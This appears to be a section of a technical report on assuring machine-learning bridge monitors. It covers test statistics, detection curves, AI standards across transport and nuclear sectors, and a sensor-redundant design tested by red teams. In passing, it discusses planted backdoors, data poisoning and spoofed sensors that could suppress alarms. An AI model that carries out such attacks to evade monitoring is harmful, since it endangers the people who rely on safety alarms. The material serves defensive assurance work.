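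**Safety requirements.** The developers turn the general requirements into measurable ones for performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that resemble the training data but differ from them, for instance when a sensor fails. They include security requirements only where these affect the safety of the output. Bridge monitors meet this condition because a suppressed alarm is a safety failure. If the requirements cover frost and dead sensors but not deliberate changes to the inputs, passing every test provides no evidence about how the monitor handles attacks.

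The data used to develop and test a learned model have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve because the data have to cover so many combinations of conditions. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. For a bridge, five temperature bands, four traffic levels, three wind speeds, ten damage locations and four severities would give 2,400, and nobody could record most of them. Hawkins and colleagues also require a separate verification set, which testers select to try to make the model fail and which the developers never see. This protects against overfitting, but if an attacker has corrupted the source of all the data, the verification set will contain the same corruption.

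During model learning, developers record why they chose the model type, settings and software, then test candidate models on data kept out of training. The record depends on their honesty, because a developer who plants a backdoor can leave it out.

Independent testers verify the model with data withheld from its developers, mathematical proof or both. Tests on the withheld data lose their value if the developers see it. A proof can show that changes to a particular input won't alter the model's output if they are below a certain size. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a result may mean little in practice, because a limit on changes in pixel values doesn't show how well a camera system will work in rain. For a bridge, a useful limit would be stated in engineering terms, such as a 5% calibration error in one accelerometer.

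**Deployment.** Engineers install the model, check that the earlier assumptions still hold and design the wider system to stay safe when the model errs. Hawkins and colleagues mention adversarial behaviour as a possible source of bad inputs at this stage but don't develop the point. In one of their examples, a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of video frames takes a majority vote over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the vote would be right 94% of the time. But voting hardly helps if an attack affects every input, as can happen when a mark hides the pedestrian from the detector in all five frames or a spoofed accelerometer gives false readings for hours.

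AMLAS mainly covers models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It is less suited to novelty detectors that learn from an unlabelled baseline. Its deployment stage also applies to every later update, so a retrained monitor needs new evidence.

### What 300 successful tests can prove

Testers often want to turn a run of successes into a failure rate. If a monitor fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, the chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, satisfies

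$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 tests, $p$ is just below 1%. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests with no failures.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 recordings came from only ten lorry crossings, and all the recordings from one crossing succeed or fail together, they amount to ten tests, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%. The vibration samples from the model bridge raise the same problem.

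The result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A monitor that passes 300 tests in summer could fail in freezing weather. The result also doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose conditions at random. If a monitor fails under one of 1,000 equally likely conditions, its true failure rate is 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of passing 300 random tests. An attacker who can find and reproduce the bad condition can make it fail every time. The classifier for the Los Alamos frame did well on ordinary test data but failed almost completely under attack.

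### Probability of detection

Non-destructive inspection, which uses methods such as ultrasound to find flaws without damaging the part, measures performance by probability of detection (POD), the chance of finding a flaw of a given size. This is a better measure than overall accuracy. Inspectors commonly want the flaw size at which a method finds at least 90% of flaws, with 95% confidence. If all flaws in a test are about the same size, 29 detections out of 29 are enough to show this, because a method with a POD of 90% would find all 29 only 4.7% of the time ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$).

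Testers usually use flaws of many sizes and fit a curve. If the signal grows in proportion to the flaw's size $a$, with random scatter on a logarithmic scale, then

$$\mathrm{POD}(a)=\Phi\left(\frac{\ln a-\ln a_{50}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $a_{50}$ is the size that the system detects half the time, $\sigma$ is the scatter and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With $a_{50}=4$ mm and $\sigma=0.2$, the system detects 90% of cracks 5.2 mm long. (A real test would add a margin for statistical uncertainty.)

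A probability-of-detection (POD) curve suits structural health monitoring because it relates the alarm to the damage an engineer cares about. A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most cracks just below the critical size. A POD curve would show these misses, provided the testers also report the false-positive rate, since lowering the alarm threshold raises the POD.

The curve can also show the effect of an attack. If an attacker reduces the signal by 20%, a crack has to be 25% longer to produce the same reading, so $a_{50}$ rises from 4 to 5 mm. The chance of detecting the 5.2 mm crack then drops from 90% to about 57%. An owner could ask for one curve from ordinary tests and another from tests in which a hostile team controls a sensor.

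Fixed sensors do create a problem that hand-held inspection largely avoids. An inspector can examine many separate flaws, whereas a bridge sensor measures the same growing crack again and again, so its readings aren't independent. One solution is to fit sensors to several specimens, grow a crack in each and record its length at the first detection. If ten specimens give an average of 5 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the lengths follow a normal distribution, the 90% detection length at 95% confidence is

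$$5+2.355\times 1\approx 7.4\ \text{mm}$$

The factor 2.355 accounts for having only ten specimens. A laboratory can make and crack ten copies of a metal fitting but not of a cable-stayed bridge, so testers would have to rely heavily on simulated damage for a whole bridge.

### Aviation in 2026

Aviation has the most detailed plans for assuring learned models, but most of them are still drafts. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a third issue of its concept paper on AI, extending it to systems that may operate with no person present. EASA had already proposed specifications in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

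The aviation industry's own standard, ED-324, is behind schedule. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, is developing it with SAE International. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on the information security of aviation AI has the same target date.

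EASA (2026) expects evidence including the system's intended function and limits, the selection and labelling of its data, and tests in normal, abnormal and rare conditions. Applicants also have to link this evidence to the safety assessment and explain how they will detect a decline in performance after release. The amount of evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the system.

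A software tool used in aviation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. By the same reasoning, crack-detection software needs less scrutiny if inspectors examine every photograph than if they see only the ones it flags.

EASA deals with deliberate attack more directly than AMLAS does. In the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, it asks applicants to consider adversarial inputs, data poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which someone learns about a model by querying it. Applicants should document their defences and verify that they work. EASA acknowledges that no protection has proved effective in all cases and expects protections to weaken faster than those for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems that fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds.

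EASA suggests using a technique called STRIP to verify a model's robustness against poisoning before it enters service. STRIP mixes an input with other images and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant, which can reveal a backdoor trigger in that input. The check would miss a backdoor if the test data did not contain its trigger.

Structural inspection is among the uses EASA is studying. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists support for visual inspection in aircraft maintenance, and the 2024 concept paper includes a use case on finding damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. These are examples for developing the guidance, not approvals, and EASA's summary of its work for September 2026 names no approved learned model.

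ARP6461, a voluntary guideline first published in 2013, covers structural monitoring of aircraft. It treats monitoring as part of maintenance, so an operator who wants to replace an inspection with sensors has to show that the sensors can do the same job. Some airlines can already use vacuum sensors to check certain wing fittings on Boeing 737s. A crack under the sensor lets air into a fine channel, and the loss of vacuum reveals the crack. Because this method needs no learned model, its failures are much easier to understand.

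### Road vehicles, rail and nuclear power

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. It calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about data, training, testing and performance in use. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under other documents, including the ISO/SAE 21434 standard and UN Regulation 155, which makes cybersecurity part of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. Authorities have approved cars that use learned models to recognise people and vehicles in camera images, but they approve the braking or steering function, not the model on its own.

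In European rail, suppliers of signalling systems must produce a safety case under EN 50129. EN 50128, the software standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, advised against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety-related software. A separate cybersecurity specification, TS 50701, adapts IEC 62443 to railways.

Nuclear regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint considerations on AI in September 2024. These build on existing nuclear practice rather than creating a new approval scheme, and UK nuclear sites already need safety cases. The closest parallel to bridge monitoring is a 2021 recommended practice for qualifying inspection systems that use machine learning, published by ENIQ, a European nuclear inspection network.

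| Sector | Status in October 2026 | Evidence | Deliberate attack | Approved learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA specifications proposed; ED-324 in draft | Data and test records linked to the safety assessment, then monitoring in service | Adversarial inputs, poisoning and queries named in EASA's guidance | None named in EASA's September summary |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 published; voluntary | Safety argument covering the model's whole life | Mainly separate cybersecurity rules | Yes, within approved driver-assistance functions |
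| Rail | General software and safety-case standards | Safety case for the signalling system | Separate specification, TS 50701 | Unclear |
| Nuclear power | Joint considerations from three regulators; general nuclear rules | Safety case or licence documents; qualification trials for inspection systems | Separate nuclear security rules | Unclear |

When safety and security are documented separately, some risks can go unexamined by either team. Safety engineers may assume that the readings are genuine, while security engineers protect the network without asking how wrong the model could be. *prEN 18282* (iTeh Standards), a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, would provide objective criteria for judging defences against poisoning and adversarial inputs. Someone would still have to decide how many missed alarms are acceptable for a bridge.

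### An assurance case for one claim

Suppose the road authority asks the toll company to support the claim that an attacker with access to one sensor cannot suppress a critical alarm. The bridge's current monitor feeds data from all sixteen accelerometers into one autoencoder, so an attacker with access to one sensor might be able to lower the damage score for the whole bridge.

A different design makes the claim much easier to defend. The supplier trains sixteen autoencoders, each on fifteen sensors, leaving out a different one each time. If $s_{-j}$ is the damage score that leaves out sensor $j$, the alarm sounds when

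$$\max_j\, s_{-j}>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Whichever sensor the attacker controls, one of the sixteen scores doesn't use it. If the genuine readings from the other fifteen sensors push that score above the threshold, the attacker can't stop the alarm by falsifying the sixteenth. This holds however clever the false signal is. It also holds for poisoned baseline data, as long as the autoencoder that leaves out a sensor never learned from it.

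The protection also increases false alarms. If each autoencoder gives a false alarm for 0.1% of hourly readings, one alone does so about every 42 days, and all sixteen together could do so as often as every 2.6 days. The attacker can also cause a false alarm easily, because fifteen of the scores depend on the compromised sensor. An engineer would then see fifteen high scores and one normal one. Real damage that affects only that sensor looks the same, so somebody has to inspect the bridge before blaming the sensor.

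| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical damage is detectable without any one sensor | POD curves from simulated damage, leaving out each sensor in turn | The simulation matches the bridge | A dangerous crack that only one sensor can detect |
| A sensor can't affect the score that leaves it out | Code review; tests with extreme values from each sensor | The sensors share no clock or data-cleaning step that one of them can disturb | An error in shared software |
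| A failed monitor doesn't look like a quiet bridge | A regular signal to the authority, with an alarm if it stops; tests with malformed messages | Somebody responds at night | An attack that stops the scores but not the signal |
| A simple alarm still works if the monitor fails | Yearly tests with a known load | It has its own sensor, power supply and data link | Damage that causes little movement |
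| Retraining doesn't undo these protections | All tests repeated for every version; approval by two people | Nobody can install a model another way | Two dishonest or careless approvers |

#### A simple alarm beside the model

The simple alarm could measure how far the midspan sinks and compare it with a fixed limit, without any machine learning. It should report directly to the road authority, because if it shared the cloud platform, one fault could silence both alarms.

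Suppose the learned monitor misses 10% of critical damage and the simple alarm misses 40%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. If the simple alarm detects only damage that the monitor also catches, together they miss 10%, and the alarm adds nothing in normal use. It still helps if an attacker silences the monitor, because the authority would then miss 40% of critical damage instead of all of it. EASA advises checking that components meant to be independent don't make the same errors.

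#### Release, retraining and hostile tests

The company could first run the new monitor alongside the existing one for a year without acting on its output, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment. The new monitor could then send alarms to the engineer, and only later be allowed to lower a barrier. A year covers all the seasons and is long enough to estimate the false-positive rate fairly well, but critical damage is so rare that the trial would give almost no information about how often the monitor misses it.

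The model should stay frozen between approved releases. After retraining, the new version would go back to shadow operation, though perhaps for a shorter time. Otherwise the evidence would come from a model that is no longer in use.

Before each stage, the authority would hire a red team, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. The team would receive the code, the weights and control of any one sensor. If they suppress an alarm that the genuine readings would have set off, the claim is false as it stands. Failure would show only that this team couldn't do it in the time available, so the argument relies mainly on the design of the sixteen scores.

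The claim would cover a vandal who can reach one sensor from the riverbank, but not the maintenance firm that calibrates all sixteen or someone with a stolen password for the cloud platform. Extending the design to cover any two sensors would take 120 autoencoders, one for each pair left out, and would probably produce still more false alarms.

### When an assurance case becomes paperwork

An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed the main dangers and that preparing it had become a box-ticking exercise. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

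People could easily make the same assumption about an old bridge. A supplier could complete the table above without anyone seriously trying to suppress an alarm. Safety researchers such as Nancy Leveson have also argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. A long document can make this worse, because few readers will reach a weak assumption near the end.

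Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate them on the main risks. The reply to the criticism is that the same failures can occur without an assurance case and are then harder to find. A red team can at least try to disprove a written claim about one sensor.

That only works if someone benefits from disproving it. The road authority could choose the red team, pay it extra for every alarm it suppresses, and require the toll company to publish failed tests as well as successful ones. The authority should also be able to keep the monitor in shadow operation when the evidence is weak, even if the company has already paid for the monitor.
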